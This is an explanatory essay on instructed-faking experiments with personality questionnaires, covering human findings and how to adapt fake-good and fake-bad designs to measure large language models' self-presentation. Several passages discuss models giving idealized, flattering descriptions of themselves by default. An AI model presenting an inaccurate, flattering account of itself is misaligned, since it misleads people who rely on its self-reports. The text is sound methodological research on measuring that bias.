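# Fake-good and fake-bad instructions as a test of how AI models present themselves

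## What the instructed-faking design measures

Psychologists use the instructed-faking design to find out how far people can distort their scores on a personality questionnaire. They give the same questionnaire under different instructions and compare the scores. They ask people in one condition to answer honestly, in another to make the best impression they can ("fake good"), and sometimes in a third to look worse than they are ("fake bad"). Researchers have begun to run the same comparison on large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. When these models fill in a questionnaire about themselves, the resulting profile tends to be flattering. Researchers can use the design to investigate how much of that profile is self-presentation, which means shaping what one says about oneself to make a particular impression.

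In *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026) gave nine language models a public-domain personality inventory. One item, "Pay attention to details", is enough to show the logic of the design. The respondent rates how accurately the statement describes them, from 1 (very inaccurate) to 7 (very accurate). In the example here, which uses invented answers, a model rates the statement in four separate conversations.

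| Condition | What comes before the item | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Default | Only the instructions for using the scale | 6 |
| Honest | A request to answer truthfully about oneself | 5 |
| Fake-good | A request to make the best possible impression | 7 |
| Fake-bad | A request to appear worse than one is | 2 |

The *instructed shift* measures how far the respondent can move its answer when told to fake. It is the answer under a faking condition minus the answer under a stated baseline. When told to fake good, this model moves up one point from its default answer, or two points from its honest one. When told to fake bad, it drops four points from its default. The *position of the default* measures how close the default answer already is to the fake-good one, on a scale where the fake-bad answer is 0 and the fake-good answer is 1. This model's default is four points above its fake-bad answer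 and one point below its fake-good answer, so its position is 0.8.

Data from people show why it helps to have both instructions. Loo and Wudel (1979), in *Estimates of Fakeability on the Eysenck Personality Questionnaire*, tested female undergraduates twice, eight weeks apart, and had complete answers from 55 of them. Everyone got the standard instructions the first time, and the second time some had to fake good and the rest had to fake bad. On neuroticism, the tendency to worry and get upset, the fake-good group's average fell from 11.59 to 4.96, while the fake-bad group's rose from 11.22 to 15.39. The students' ordinary answers were therefore a little under 0.4 of the way from the fake-bad average to the fake-good average, well away from both.

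Psychoticism, the questionnaire's scale for a cold and hostile disposition, showed a different pattern. The ordinary averages were 1.72 and 1.60. Faking good lowered the score to 1.09, and faking bad raised it to 21.86. That puts the ordinary answers at about 0.97, very close to the fake-good profile. But most of the students presumably were not cold and hostile, and a score that starts near the bottom of a scale has little room to fall, so this closeness is not good evidence that they were flattering themselves in their ordinary answers.

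### Questionnaires, traits and scores

A personality questionnaire is a list of short statements about how someone usually behaves, thinks or feels. The researcher groups the statements by trait, reverses the scoring of those that describe the opposite of the trait (agreeing with "Shirk my duties" lowers the conscientiousness score), and combines the answers into a score for each trait. Employers use these scores to predict how a candidate will behave at work. *Faking Personality Assessment*, from the test publisher Hogrefe, points out that the prediction depends on the scores reflecting the candidate's actual traits.

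Most work on language models uses one of two sets of traits. The Big Five are agreeableness ("Respect others"), conscientiousness ("Make plans and stick to them"), extraversion ("Make friends easily"), neuroticism ("Get stressed out easily") and openness to experience ("Have a vivid imagination"). People generally approve of low scores on neuroticism and high scores on the other four. The Dark Triad consists of traits that people dislike in others. Popa, Cola and colleagues (2026), in *Faking Good and Faking Bad in LLMs*, describe Machiavellianism as strategic manipulation and lying for long-term gain, narcissism as grandiosity and entitlement with a need for flattery, and psychopathy as impulsive, antisocial behavior with little empathy. Respondents who fake good lower their scores on these scales, so interpreting a rise or fall in a score requires knowing which trait it measures.

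In a *rating item*, such as the one about details, the respondent rates how much they agree with a single statement. Rating items are easy to fake because a respondent can give every admirable statement a 7. In a *forced-choice item*, the respondent picks which of several statements fits best. Okada and colleagues built 30 pairs of statements for this purpose, one of which sets "Treat all people equally" against "Complete tasks successfully". Both statements had the highest possible desirability rating, 9 out of 9, so wanting to look good gives the respondent no reason to pick one over the other. The two statements in a pair never differed by more than 0.18 points in desirability.

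This format makes scoring more complicated. Each answer gives a point to one trait in a pair at the expense of the other, so simple totals cannot show whether one respondent has more of a trait than another. Okada and colleagues instead estimate a *latent score*, the trait level that best accounts for the pattern of answers under a statistical model.

Questionnaires also differ in length and scale, so a shift of six points is hard to interpret by itself. Researchers therefore divide the average shift by a standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread around their average, to get a *standardized effect size*. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. In Loo and Wudel's fake-good group, neuroticism fell by 6.63 points, and the ordinary scores had a standard deviation of 5.03, which gives an effect size of about 1.3. Dividing by the standard deviation of the individual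 shifts instead gives about 1.2. The two results are close here but won't always be, so anyone comparing effect sizes across studies needs to know which standard deviation each study used.

### Why psychologists told people to fake

Psychologists have doubted self-reports for nearly as long as they have used personality questionnaires. In 1936 Kelly, Miles and Terman reported that people could shift their scores on a test of masculinity and femininity in either direction once they knew what it measured. Clinicians worried more about malingering, the feigning of illness for some advantage. In a study published in 1946, Paul Meehl and Starke Hathaway had 54 psychological trainees fill in the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, a long clinical questionnaire, as if they were trying to avoid the military draft. On one of the inventory's built-in validity checks, 96 percent of the trainees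 scored suspiciously high.

That exercise served both purposes psychologists had for the design. It showed whether people could fake the test, and it gave researchers answers they knew to be fake, on which they could try out a detector. With ordinary respondents, researchers don't know who is faking. Zickar and Drasgow later used instructed answers to test detectors in *Detecting Faking on a Personality Instrument Using Appropriateness Measurement*. They knew which respondents had been told to fake good, so they could count how many of them each method caught and how many honest respondents it wrongly flagged. Their statistical method, which uses the pattern of answers to individual items, caught more fakers than the older approach at low false-positive rates.

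An older way to detect faking is to add a scale meant to catch liars, but a high score on such a scale can also reflect what a person is really like. These scales are meant to measure *socially desirable responding*, which is choosing the answer that people approve of over the one that describes you accurately. Allen Edwards took the items for an early scale from the Minnesota inventory, so many of them concerned symptoms. Crowne and Marlowe (1960), in *A New Scale of Social Desirability Independent of Psychopathology*, objected that a student who denies having disturbed sleep may just sleep well. They wrote a new scale of 33 statements about conduct that the culture approves of but that hardly anyone manages all the time, such as "I have never intensely disliked anyone". A person who claims a great many of these virtues is probably embellishing, but some people really are unusually considerate,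 and Hogrefe notes that scores on scales of this type rise with conscientiousness and agreeableness. Using these scales to correct personality scores has done little or nothing to improve predictions of job performance.

By the 1980s, researchers routinely compared honest, fake-good and fake-bad groups. Krahé (1989), in *Faking personality profiles on a standard personality inventory*, calls this "a common approach" and cites studies going back to 1974. She lists malingerers, job applicants and prisoners hoping for parole among those with something to gain from faking. They do not all want to make the same impression, and her own experiment tested how well people can aim at a particular one. She asked 72 first-year students to answer as a young person who wants a careers counsellor to recommend, or advise against, a certain course of study. Their average scores on the targeted trait fell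 in the top or bottom tenth of the population, and they also adjusted related traits to match. Furnham, in *Faking Personality Questionnaires*, had more than fifty people present themselves as the ideal librarian, advertising executive or banker, and got a different profile for each job, so what counts as "good" depends on whom the person is trying to impress.

Two studies from 1997 are directly relevant to the work with models. Adrian Furnham's *Knowing and Faking One's Five-Factor Personality Score* is the source of the instructions that Okada and colleagues gave their models almost thirty years later. The honest version asks respondents to present themselves as they really are, and the fake-good version asks for "the best possible light". In *Effects of Faking Set on Validity of the Neo-FFI*, Topping and O'Gorman (1997) gave a Big Five questionnaire to 121 students under honest or fake-good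 instructions. Average scores differed on four of the five traits. The researchers then collected ratings of each student from people who had known them for at least a year, so they could compare the students' answers with other people's judgments.

### What changes when the respondent is a language model

The procedure is easy to apply to AI models. The researcher gives the same items under different instructions and subtracts one set of scores from the other. Models also have a good idea of what people approve of, which a faker needs. When Okada and colleagues had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rate the desirability of 100 adjectives describing character, each model's ratings correlated at 0.95 with those of large human samples. But a model may not use that knowledge in its answers. *"Test-Wiseness" on Personality Scales* (1967) reports that people's skill at judging the desirability of items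 was mostly unrelated to their skill at shifting their own scores.

Motive is harder to carry over to language models. Hogrefe defines faking as deliberate and goal-directed, and human studies often supply the goal with a story. *An Item-Level Analysis for Detecting Faking on Personality Tests*, for instance, had participants imagine applying for a job they really wanted. A student can draw on real experience of wanting a job, but a language model has no job or parole hearing at stake, and the incentive exists only as text in the prompt. Popa and colleagues supply that text by describing a situation, such as selection for a post at a treatment center, without saying what impression to give. This is *implicit framing*, as opposed to an *explicit instruction* to look good or bad. If the scores move under implicit framing, the model has worked out from the description which answers would be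 advantageous, but this doesn't show that it wants anything.

Explicit instructions raise a different problem, because developers train these models to do what the user asks. A person told to fake good has to set aside a habit of answering for themselves, and may do it half-heartedly. For a model, "make a good impression" is one more request, not obviously different in kind from a request to write in a certain style. A large shift under explicit instruction shows that the model can produce the flattering profile and that it complied, but it is weak evidence about what the model does when nobody has asked it to fake. The request to be honest is also an instruction, and a model might respond with answers that only sound candid.

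Models are much better subjects than people in one respect, because a model can begin every condition in a fresh conversation with no memory of the others. Human participants remember the first round, which is one reason to leave weeks between sessions. Using separate groups avoids that problem, but the groups may differ from the start, as Loo and Wudel's did on the lie scale. A researcher can also repeat the whole experiment on a model thousands of times, which makes the results for that model more precise. But a thousand runs of GPT-5 are more like repeated measurements of one person than measurements of a thousand people, so the spread between runs is not equivalent to the spread between people used in a human effect size.

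The questionnaires themselves fit AI models less well. Popa and colleagues object that tests written for people assume introspection and stable inner states, while a model's answers can change with the wording of the prompt or the order of the items. Some items describe things a model does not do, such as chores and going to parties. A model also has no friends who have known it for a year and whose ratings could be used to check its answers. Okada and colleagues get around this by assigning each model 50 *personas*, invented characters with known trait levels, and asking it to answer as each character would. They can then check whether the answers match the intended profile. But this measures how faking distorts a role, and they deliberately leave out the default condition, in which the model answers as itself with no cue about being honest or making an impression.

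The default condition matters most for studying how a model describes itself. Human studies rarely separate it from the honest condition, and Loo and Wudel label their baseline "standard or honest." With language models, there is good reason to separate the two. Okada and colleagues find it unsurprising that models give idealized answers, since developers train most of them to be helpful and avoid offense. If that training also shaped how a model talks about itself, its ordinary self-description may already be partly self-presentation, and nearly as favorable as it would be under an instruction to fake good.

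## What people do when told to fake

Telling people to fake good raises their scores on personality questionnaires. Viswesvaran and Ones pooled experiments in 1999 and found an average increase of 0.50 standard deviations when one group answered honestly and another faked, and 0.70 when the same people answered under both instructions.

Scores for conscientiousness and emotional stability (the opposite of neuroticism) usually change the most when people are told to fake. Boss, König and Melchers (2015), in *Faking good and faking bad among military conscripts*, report that conscientiousness scores rose by nearly one standard deviation in the experiments that tested people twice. A rise that large would move someone from the middle of the honest group to above roughly four-fifths of it.

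### Why faking bad can move scores further

Faking good should lower scores on the Dark Triad. Walker, Double and colleagues (2022), in *How much can people fake on the dark triad?*, found enough experiments for a meta-analysis only on psychopathy. In every estimate, faking bad changed scores more than faking good did. Overall psychopathy scores fell by 0.40 standard deviations when people faked good and rose by 1.88 when they faked bad. Some experiments reported the two components of psychopathy separately. Scores for primary psychopathy, mostly callousness and manipulation, fell by 0.56 and rose by 1.69. Scores for secondary psychopathy, mostly impulsive and antisocial behavior, fell by 0.96 and rose by 1.50. Both falls are larger than the overall one, presumably because each estimate drew on a different set of studies.

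Most of it probably comes from where honest scores lie. In *Faking good and bad on self-reports versus informant-reports of Dark Triad personality*, Walker and MacCann (2024) gave several questionnaires to 834 undergraduates. Some answered honestly. Others were asked to imagine that the test was part of the selection for a job they really wanted, or for one they really didn't want. The averages below come from the students who described themselves. The last column places the honest average on the same 0-to-1 scale used for the position of the default, where 0 is the look-bad average and 1 is the look-good average.

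| Questionnaire scale | Honest | Look good | Look bad | Position of the honest average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychopathy (Dirty Dozen, 5-point) | 1.87 | 1.33 | 4.50 | 0.83 |
| Machiavellianism (Dirty Dozen, 5-point) | 2.21 | 1.71 | 4.18 | 0.80 |
| Machiavellianism (Five Factor inventory, 5-point) | 2.96 | 3.44 | 2.37 | 0.55 |
| Vulnerable narcissism (6-point) | 2.76 | 1.91 | 4.02 | 0.60 |
| Grandiose narcissism (6-point) | 3.26 | 3.20 | 3.15 | Not meaningful |

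The honest average for psychopathy was 1.87 on a scale from 1 to 5, so it could fall by at most 0.87 points but rise by up to 3.13. Students who wanted the job lowered it by 0.54, and students who didn't want the job raised it by 2.63. Both groups used well over half of the available range. In standard deviations, however, the shifts were 0.85 and 3.50, and a reader who saw only these figures might conclude that people are four times better at looking bad than at looking good.

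The position of 0.83 is a useful comparison for the work on language models. Even though these students were told to be honest, their average was most of the way to the look-good end, as was the honest average for psychoticism in Loo and Wudel's experiment. When honest scores are nearer the middle of the scale, the asymmetry can disappear or reverse, as it did for neuroticism in the same experiment.

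Scores on the two Machiavellianism scales moved in opposite directions. They fell on the Dirty Dozen, whose items are about manipulating others to get one's way, which no applicant would want to admit. They rose on the Five Factor inventory, which includes statements such as "I work hard to pursue my goals" that students who wanted the job were more willing to endorse. Grandiose narcissism scores hardly changed, perhaps because agreeing with an item like "I can usually talk my way out of anything" is both a boast and an admission. PsyPost's *People hide psychopathy but highlight narcissism when trying to look good* describes another experiment, in which people who faked good lowered their psychopathy and sadism scores but played up their narcissism. Predicting which way people will fake a trait therefore requires checking the scale's items, because the trait's name is not a reliable guide.

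Walker and MacCann also had about half of their students describe an imagined friend instead of themselves. The results were much the same. The friend's psychopathy score fell from 1.73 to 1.22 for a wanted job and rose to 4.38 for an unwanted one. People can therefore shift scores substantially even when describing someone whose inner life they have no access to. They mostly need a sense of which answers an employer would like.

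Boss and colleagues found the same asymmetry outside the laboratory. Military service is compulsory for Swiss men, and some conscripts want a career in the army while others would rather be sent home. The researchers obtained personality scores for 918 conscripts and, after the army had made its decisions, asked them how they had answered. Of those who replied, 83 admitted making themselves look worse and 115 admitted making themselves look better. Those who made themselves look worse scored 0.63 to 0.81 standard deviations below the 714 who said they had been truthful, while those who made themselves look better scored only 0.10 to 0.26 above that group.

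Here too the truthful group was already near the good end, averaging 4.51 out of 6 on conscientiousness, for example. But Boss and colleagues also offer other explanations. People may be more strongly motivated to avoid something than to get it. Conscripts who wanted to serve may have answered fairly honestly because they hoped for a suitable posting. It is also easier to admit to faking when you have no army career to lose. The conscripts sorted themselves into these groups, so the differences in their scores reflect real differences between the groups as well as faking.

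### Rating items and forced-choice items

Forced-choice questionnaires are meant to leave a faker with no obviously better answer, and they seem to reduce the shift in scores. Christiansen, Burns and Montgomery reported in 2005 that faking moved scores by 0.96 on a rating questionnaire and by 0.26 on a forced-choice one. But Heggestad and colleagues found in 2006 that faking harmed both formats to a similar degree.

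The size of the benefit is uncertain. *Examining the fakability of forced-choice individual differences measures* (Cao, 2016) pooled studies that compared forced-choice scores in low-stakes and high-stakes settings, and found an average inflation of only 0.05. Inflation was larger for traits that mattered to the job. The journal version of that analysis, *Does Forcing Reduce Faking?* (Cao and Drasgow, 2019), drew more than 120,000 of its respondents from research on a single test, and Trent and colleagues (2020) objected to how that research had collected its honest answers. The supposedly honest respondents took the test alongside other tests that counted towards real selection, and nobody told them that this one was only for research. If they were also trying to impress, the two groups would differ little whatever the format.

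Martínez, Salgado and Lado (2022), in *Quasi-ipsative Forced-Choice Personality Inventories and the Control of Faking*, ran an experiment to separate faking from other changes between two sittings. They assigned 246 people to four groups with different sequences of instructions, and everyone took the same forced-choice questionnaire twice, two or three weeks apart. The average observed shift across the Big Five was 0.21. The researchers attribute 0.12 of that to transient error, meaning variation in answers from one occasion to the next, which leaves 0.09 for faking. The result comes from one questionnaire, of a type in which a gain on one trait does not automatically cost points on another. If the result holds more widely, some published shifts from people who took a test twice are too large as estimates of faking.

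### What people can do and what they actually do

The main objection to all these experiments is that they show what people can do when a researcher tells them to fake, which may not be what they do when something is at stake. Martínez and colleagues describe this as the difference between maximum and typical performance. You can't work out how fast a runner walks to work from her fastest time over 100 meters. Experiments with fake-good instructions are designed to produce the largest possible difference, while comparisons of real applicants with other people pick up whatever distortion occurs naturally.

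Birkeland, Manson and colleagues (2006), in *A Meta-analytic Investigation of Applicant Faking on Personality Measures*, pooled 33 natural comparisons between job applicants and non-applicants. Applicants scored higher by 0.45 standard deviations on conscientiousness, 0.44 on emotional stability, 0.13 on openness and 0.11 on extraversion. For some jobs, such as sales, the ranking of traits by size of difference was quite different, which suggests that applicants concentrate on the traits they think the job requires.

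These differences are smaller than the instructed ones, though it's easy to exaggerate how much smaller. Birkeland and colleagues compared separate groups of people, so their result is best compared with experiments that did the same. Those experiments found an average difference of 0.50, against about 0.30 for the applicants. The applicant figure may understate faking, because non-applicants often already have the job, and an employer may have hired them partly for being conscientious. Later reviews of applicants have found larger gaps, and Martínez and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Salgado in which real-life and laboratory estimates were very similar.

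Testing the same people both as applicants and in a low-stakes setting avoids comparing unlike groups. Hu and Connelly (2021), in *Faking by actual applicants on personality tests*, found 20 studies that did this. Scores were moderately higher when people were applying, and they varied slightly less from person to person. The difference was larger when the application came first, possibly because people who have already given candid answers feel some pull to repeat them. The order of testing can also affect estimates in laboratory studies.

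In 2007, Hogan and colleagues studied rejected applicants who took the same test again six months later. The applicants had good reason to try harder the second time, but their average scores hardly changed. *Applicant Faking on Personality Tests* (Tett and Simonet, 2021) quotes the researchers' conclusion, "all faking all the time", by which they meant that people always present themselves as they want others to see them, so faking on a test doesn't matter. But both tests were part of a job application. Someone who exaggerated equally both times would get similar scores, so the result doesn't show how far either set of scores was from a candid one.

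Applicants also fake in different ways. Tett and Simonet describe some who embellish the truth, some who claim the opposite of what they believe about themselves, and some who disregard their own traits and pick the answer the employer would like. An instruction to make the best possible impression pushes everyone towards the last of these. In real selection the types are mixed, and some applicants don't fake. Suppose half of a group raised their scores by 0.9 standard deviations and the other half answered honestly. The average rise would be 0.45, about what Birkeland and colleagues found for conscientiousness, but no one's score would have risen by that amount.

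This is why defenders of instructed faking use it to estimate the upper range of faking. It shows roughly how much a questionnaire's scores would move if everyone tried to fake, which is worth knowing before relying on the questionnaire. I don't think the estimate can be a strict upper limit, though.

 Students with nothing at stake may fake half-heartedly, and an applicant who badly needs the job may put in more effort than they do.

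### Rank order and prediction

Faking matters to an employer because it can change the order of candidates, which would stay the same if everyone raised their score by the same amount. People differ in how much they want to fake and in how well they do it, so a less conscientious candidate who fakes well can outrank a more conscientious one who answers candidly. In *How Emotional Intelligence Might Get You the Job*, 129 students answered a personality inventory honestly and then as applicants for two very different jobs, lawyer and file clerk. They changed their scores to suit each job. Those who rated themselves as good at handling emotions and social situations did this better, even after the researchers controlled for general mental ability and the Big Five personality traits.

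Faking can also make scores on different traits correlate more strongly. Among the Swiss conscripts, these correlations were strongest in the men who were either very keen or very reluctant to serve, averaging 0.56 in the most reluctant group. Someone who wants to look unfit for the army will mark himself down on conscientiousness, extraversion and everything else that seems relevant, and the scores then partly reflect one overall impression, good or bad.

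To measure how much faking reduces a test's usefulness, psychologists use the validity coefficient, the correlation between test scores and a later outcome such as a manager's rating of job performance. Speer, Delacruz and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Impact of Faking on the Criterion-Related Validity of Personality Assessments*, collected 80 pairs of samples, each with one honest group and one that had a reason or an instruction to fake. Faking lowered the coefficients by 0.05 to 0.08, depending on the trait. The coefficients are small to begin with, so the faked scores kept only 64 to 72 percent of the honest scores' predictive value. The loss was largest for conscientiousness and emotional stability, the traits that people usually shift the most.

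This is also some of the best evidence that instructed faking resembles faking by real applicants. The motivated group was following instructions in 55 of the pairs and consisted of actual applicants in 25, and validity fell in both sets. Even if an experiment overstates how much the average applicant's score shifts, it can still correctly show that faking makes the scores less informative.

In *Personality Test Validity Differs Between Low-Stakes and High-Stakes Employment Settings*, Loy, Christiansen and colleagues found a bigger loss in matched studies, where the coefficient was 0.27 in low-stakes settings and 0.12 in high-stakes ones. In unmatched studies it was 0.17 and 0.13, respectively. The unmatched comparison covers far more people but mixes in other differences between the studies. The two teams agree on the direction, but the size of the loss is unsettled.

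Some psychologists argue that faking could improve prediction. A person who can work out what an employer wants and present it convincingly may also be good with customers, and a few studies have found higher validity where people had reason to fake. The pooled results count against this as a general rule. Tett and Simonet raise another objection, which would apply even if the correlations rose. A conscientiousness score that predicts performance because it picks up social skill no longer measures conscientiousness, and an employer who reads it as if it did will misjudge the person.

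A smaller shift does not guarantee better prediction either. Cao had 1,559 people fake a vocational interest questionnaire with a particular job in mind. On the forced-choice version, people inflated interests unrelated to the job less than they did on the rating version, but they inflated the relevant interest just as much. Faking reduced the scores' predictive value equally in both formats.

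## Setting up the conditions, the instructions and the questionnaire

Before writing any instructions, a researcher has to decide whether the model will answer the questionnaire as itself or as a persona whose traits the researcher has chosen.

### The model as itself or a persona

Assigning personas to the model, as Okada and colleagues did, lets the researcher know what the answers should look like. They drew each character's five trait levels at random, in combinations that resemble those found in people, and turned each level into a sentence of adjectives, using words such as "extremely" and "a bit" to set the strength. Without known traits to check against, a questionnaire that pushed every score towards the middle would look resistant to faking even though it measured nothing. Fifty characters also provide a spread of scores, which a single model answering for itself does not.

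Personas can't show how the model describes itself. A model playing an anxious, disorganized character starts with a poor profile and has plenty of room to improve it, while the same model answering as itself may start near the top. The shift is also ambiguous, because if the anxious character reports being calm, the model may be playing an anxious person who wants to impress, or it may have dropped the character. Checking whether the faked scores still rise and fall with the assigned traits would help to tell which.

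A persona's effect on questionnaire answers also may not carry over to a model's other behavior. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) reports that demographic personas changed models' questionnaire answers in the direction expected for the group. The same personas also changed how likely the models were to generate particular text, but those changes did not follow the human pattern.

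In a study of self-presentation, the prompt has to tell the model to answer as itself. Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, gave 50 models a large set of questionnaires under three prompts. One did not say who the respondent was, another asked for the answers of a typical human, and the third asked the model to answer as itself, using whatever in its own workings came closest to the human experience in question. Under the open prompt, 7.1 percent of answers were missing or unusable, compared with 3.1 percent for the typical human and 3.3 percent for the model as itself. The models also disagreed with one another more under the open prompt than when they simulated a human, especially on items about mental imagery, inner speech and empathy, where some models seem readier than others to claim an inner life.

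A model might rate "Get stressed out easily" as very inaccurate to make itself look good, or because it treats stress as something an AI does not have. Either way, its neuroticism score goes down. Using the same sentence in every condition to say that the statements are about the AI model itself at least keeps the respondent constant.

The default instruction should only ask the model to answer as itself. The answer-as-yourself prompt that Plisiecki and colleagues used also tells the model to reflect on its actual processing and not on what an AI "should" say. That is close to a request for honesty, so the prompt would not work as a default condition. Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, also had nine models answer as themselves, but their standard instructions included safety constraints, which could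 easily push answers towards the approved end of the scale.

### Which conditions to run

The default and honest conditions need to be separate because the difference between them is worth measuring. A study that had only honest and fake-good conditions, or that treated the honest condition as the default, could not measure it.

Baselines in published studies often fall between the two. Popa and colleagues told their models that the answers were private and that nobody would judge them. This removes a reason to impress but doesn't ask the models to be truthful. If models respond to such an assurance, their baseline will be less flattering than their default, and the shift to fake-good will look larger when measured from the baseline than from the default.

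That baseline was also much shorter than the prompts it was compared with. It has 25 words, and the longest prompt describing a job or court assessment has about 60. Extra text on any subject can change a model's answers, so the researcher needs a neutral condition, with an instruction of the same length, in the same place, that does not mention honesty, impressions or evaluation. Suppose a model's conscientiousness score averages 6.0 by default, 6.2 with the neutral instruction and 6.5 with the fake-good one. The fake-good score is 0.5 above the default, but 0.2 of that difference also appears with the neutral instruction.

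### Wording the instructions

Usefully, the honest and fake-good instructions that Okada and colleagues took from Furnham begin the same way and differ only in the request. Okada and colleagues did not run a fake-bad condition, but one is easy to write by changing "good" to "bad" and "best" to "worst". The table gives a shortened set of instructions, each 17 or 18 words long.

| Condition | Instruction added to the questionnaire |
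|---|---|
| Default | None |
| Neutral | Please read the statement below and then answer. The scale has seven points, running from 1 to 7. |
| Honest | Please try to be as honest as possible when you answer. Present yourself as you really are. |
| Fake-good | Please try to give a really good impression when you answer. Present yourself in the best possible light. |
| Fake-bad | Please try to give a really bad impression when you answer. Present yourself in the worst possible light. |

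"Bad" is vaguer than "good", because there are several ways to look bad. In an extra experiment with explicit instructions, Popa and colleagues asked for a ruthless executive in one prompt and a seriously impaired defendant in another. On a Big Five questionnaire, the executive would score low on agreeableness but might be calm, while the defendant would score high on neuroticism. The choice of instruction affects both the fake-bad shift and the position of the default, because the fake-bad score is the zero point for that position. In the opening example, the position was 0.8. If a milder fake-bad instruction had produced a 4 instead of a 2, the position would be 0.67 for the same default answer. A general request to present oneself in the worst possible light is the natural counterpart of the fake-good instruction, and paraphrases of it should not drift towards cruelty or illness.

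Explicit instructions are the right choice for fixing the two ends of the scale because there is little doubt about what they mean. Implicit framing is more ambiguous. Popa and colleagues acknowledge that a model could interpret their implicit fake-bad prompts as encouraging undesirable traits or as a signal to avoid them. If scores hardly change under an implicit prompt, it is hard to know whether the model recognized the incentive but did not act on it, or did not recognize it.

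Job interviews and court hearings also imply a human respondent, which is a problem if the study is about the model answering as itself, because they change who is answering as well as what is at stake. A better situation would be an organization that will read the answers before choosing which AI model to deploy. The matching control would keep the same organization and questionnaire, but the choice would already have been made.

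### Choosing the questionnaire

Scores need room to move in both directions. *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?* (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2025) scored nine models from 0 to 100 on the Big Five and the Dark Triad. GPT-4 and an early Claude Sonnet both scored 0 on psychopathy, so no instruction could have lowered their scores. They scored 93 and 91 on conscientiousness, which leaves little room for improvement, but only 35 and 27 on extraversion. A fake-good instruction might raise extraversion a lot and leave psychopathy unchanged, but that difference would not measure how willing the models were to fake each trait.

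A seven-point scale leaves more room for answers to change between conditions than a yes-or-no question does, and moderately desirable statements leave more than statements nobody would reject. Dropping every item on which the model's default answer is already at the ceiling would select items by their results and make the default look less flattering. The researcher should choose items on other grounds and report how many were at the ceiling or floor.

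Researchers need to know the desirable direction for each item as well as for each trait. Okada and colleagues had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each rate every statement 30 times, from 1 (very undesirable) to 9 (very desirable), and averaged the results. "Remain calm under pressure" scored 9.00, "Am the life of the party" scored 6.47, and "Don't talk a lot" scored 4.98, almost exactly neutral. A model trying to look good has no obvious answer to that last item, even though it counts towards extraversion, which people generally approve of.

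These ratings have two limitations for a study in which models answer as themselves. The raters judged how desirable each trait is in an adult person, and people may want something different from an AI. For example, it would be odd for a chatbot to claim to be the life of the party, and people may prefer modesty about having feelings to warmth. The two raters were also among the nine models that took the questionnaire, an overlap that human raters avoid. Plisiecki and colleagues had three psychology interns rate 300 items for desirability, and the interns' agreement was 0.73, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Asking people to rate each statement twice, once for a person and once for an AI assistant, would show which items are desirable in one but undesirable in the other.

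Most of the items discussed so far are statements for the respondent to rate, but Lee and colleagues built their test, TRAIT, from scenarios. They started with 71 statements from two human questionnaires, which GPT-4 expanded into 1,600 descriptions of behavior. GPT-4 then worked each description into five everyday situations from a large database of common-sense knowledge, producing 8,000 items, 1,000 for each of eight traits. Each item has two options that fit someone high on the trait and two that fit someone low on it, and the trait score reflects how strongly the model favors the high options. In one extraversion item, a user who walks to clear their mind finds that inviting friends makes the walk social instead of peaceful, and asks what to do. The options include starting solo walks and keeping the walks social. Two psychology professionals judged a sample of 200 items and correctly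 identified whether the options were high or low 97.5 percent of the time.

Using scenarios avoids many refusals. Across eight mostly small models, Lee and colleagues found that the models refused 53.9 percent of the statements in the Big Five Inventory, a standard 44-item questionnaire, when they could reply freely. They refused only 3.1 percent of TRAIT's Big Five scenario items. But a model that recommends a solo walk to a user is giving advice, not claiming to be solitary. If a fake-good instruction changes TRAIT scores, it has changed the model's choices, which is worth knowing but is not quite a change in self-description. TRAIT therefore works better alongside a statement questionnaire than as a replacement for one.

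Statement items also make it obvious what they measure. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* reports that when researchers removed explicit cues to the trait, models' answers became less consistent across items meant to measure the same thing. Obvious items are an advantage for finding out how far a model can move its scores. Pairs of equally desirable statements are meant to make faking hard, so a study of the full range should use rating items as its main measure.

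Researchers can also rewrite human statements to fit a model. *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, by Tosato, Helbling and colleagues, changes "Is depressed, blue" to "Focuses on negative aspects". The rewritten items are less odd when applied to a model, but answers to them varied about as much as answers to the originals, and nobody has yet validated them. The original items at least allow a comparison with people.

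### Why one wording is not enough

A fake-good instruction changes both the meaning and the wording of a prompt, and models respond to both. In *The Unsampled Truth*, Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026) set out to measure the effect of wording. They had 13 small open models answer two personality questionnaires as five different personas. They wrote or collected five versions each of the persona description, the task instruction, the questionnaire item and the answer labels (1 to 5, A to E and so on). The five versions of each part were supposed to mean the same thing, and combining them gave 625 prompts for each pairing of persona and item.

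One study measured the distance between two sets of answers as the average number of scale steps that answers would have to move to turn one set into the other. On the Big Five Inventory's five-point scale, the average distance between equivalent prompts ranged from 0.50 to 1.05 steps, depending on the model. Changes to the task instruction and the answer labels usually had a larger effect than paraphrases of the persona or the item. This complicates instructed-faking studies, because the instruction is what the researcher varies.

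They then compared the effect of wording with the effect of changing the persona. For each item, they divided the total variation explained by the four kinds of wording change by that total plus the variation explained by the persona. A share above 50 percent means that wording explains more of the variation than the persona does. Many items exceeded 50 percent, and some still did in models with 14 billion parameters, the largest they tested.

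Despite these results, a fake-good instruction may still affect scores more than wording does. The personas were ordinary people described by their hobbies and habits, who may not differ much on a given trait, and "make the best possible impression" is a much stronger instruction. Frontier models may also be less sensitive to wording than small ones. Wording is most likely to distort the comparison between the default and honest conditions, because the difference between them may be only a fraction of a scale point, and an equivalent rewording could produce a gap of that size.

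*From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), a review, cites work in which small changes, such as to answer labels, made models change their answers more than 70 percent of the time. Tosato and colleagues found that changing only the order of the questions made answers to the same question vary with a standard deviation above 0.3 on a five-point scale, even in models with more than 400 billion parameters. Paraphrasing the questions increased the variation further in the four models they tested that had at least 50 billion parameters.

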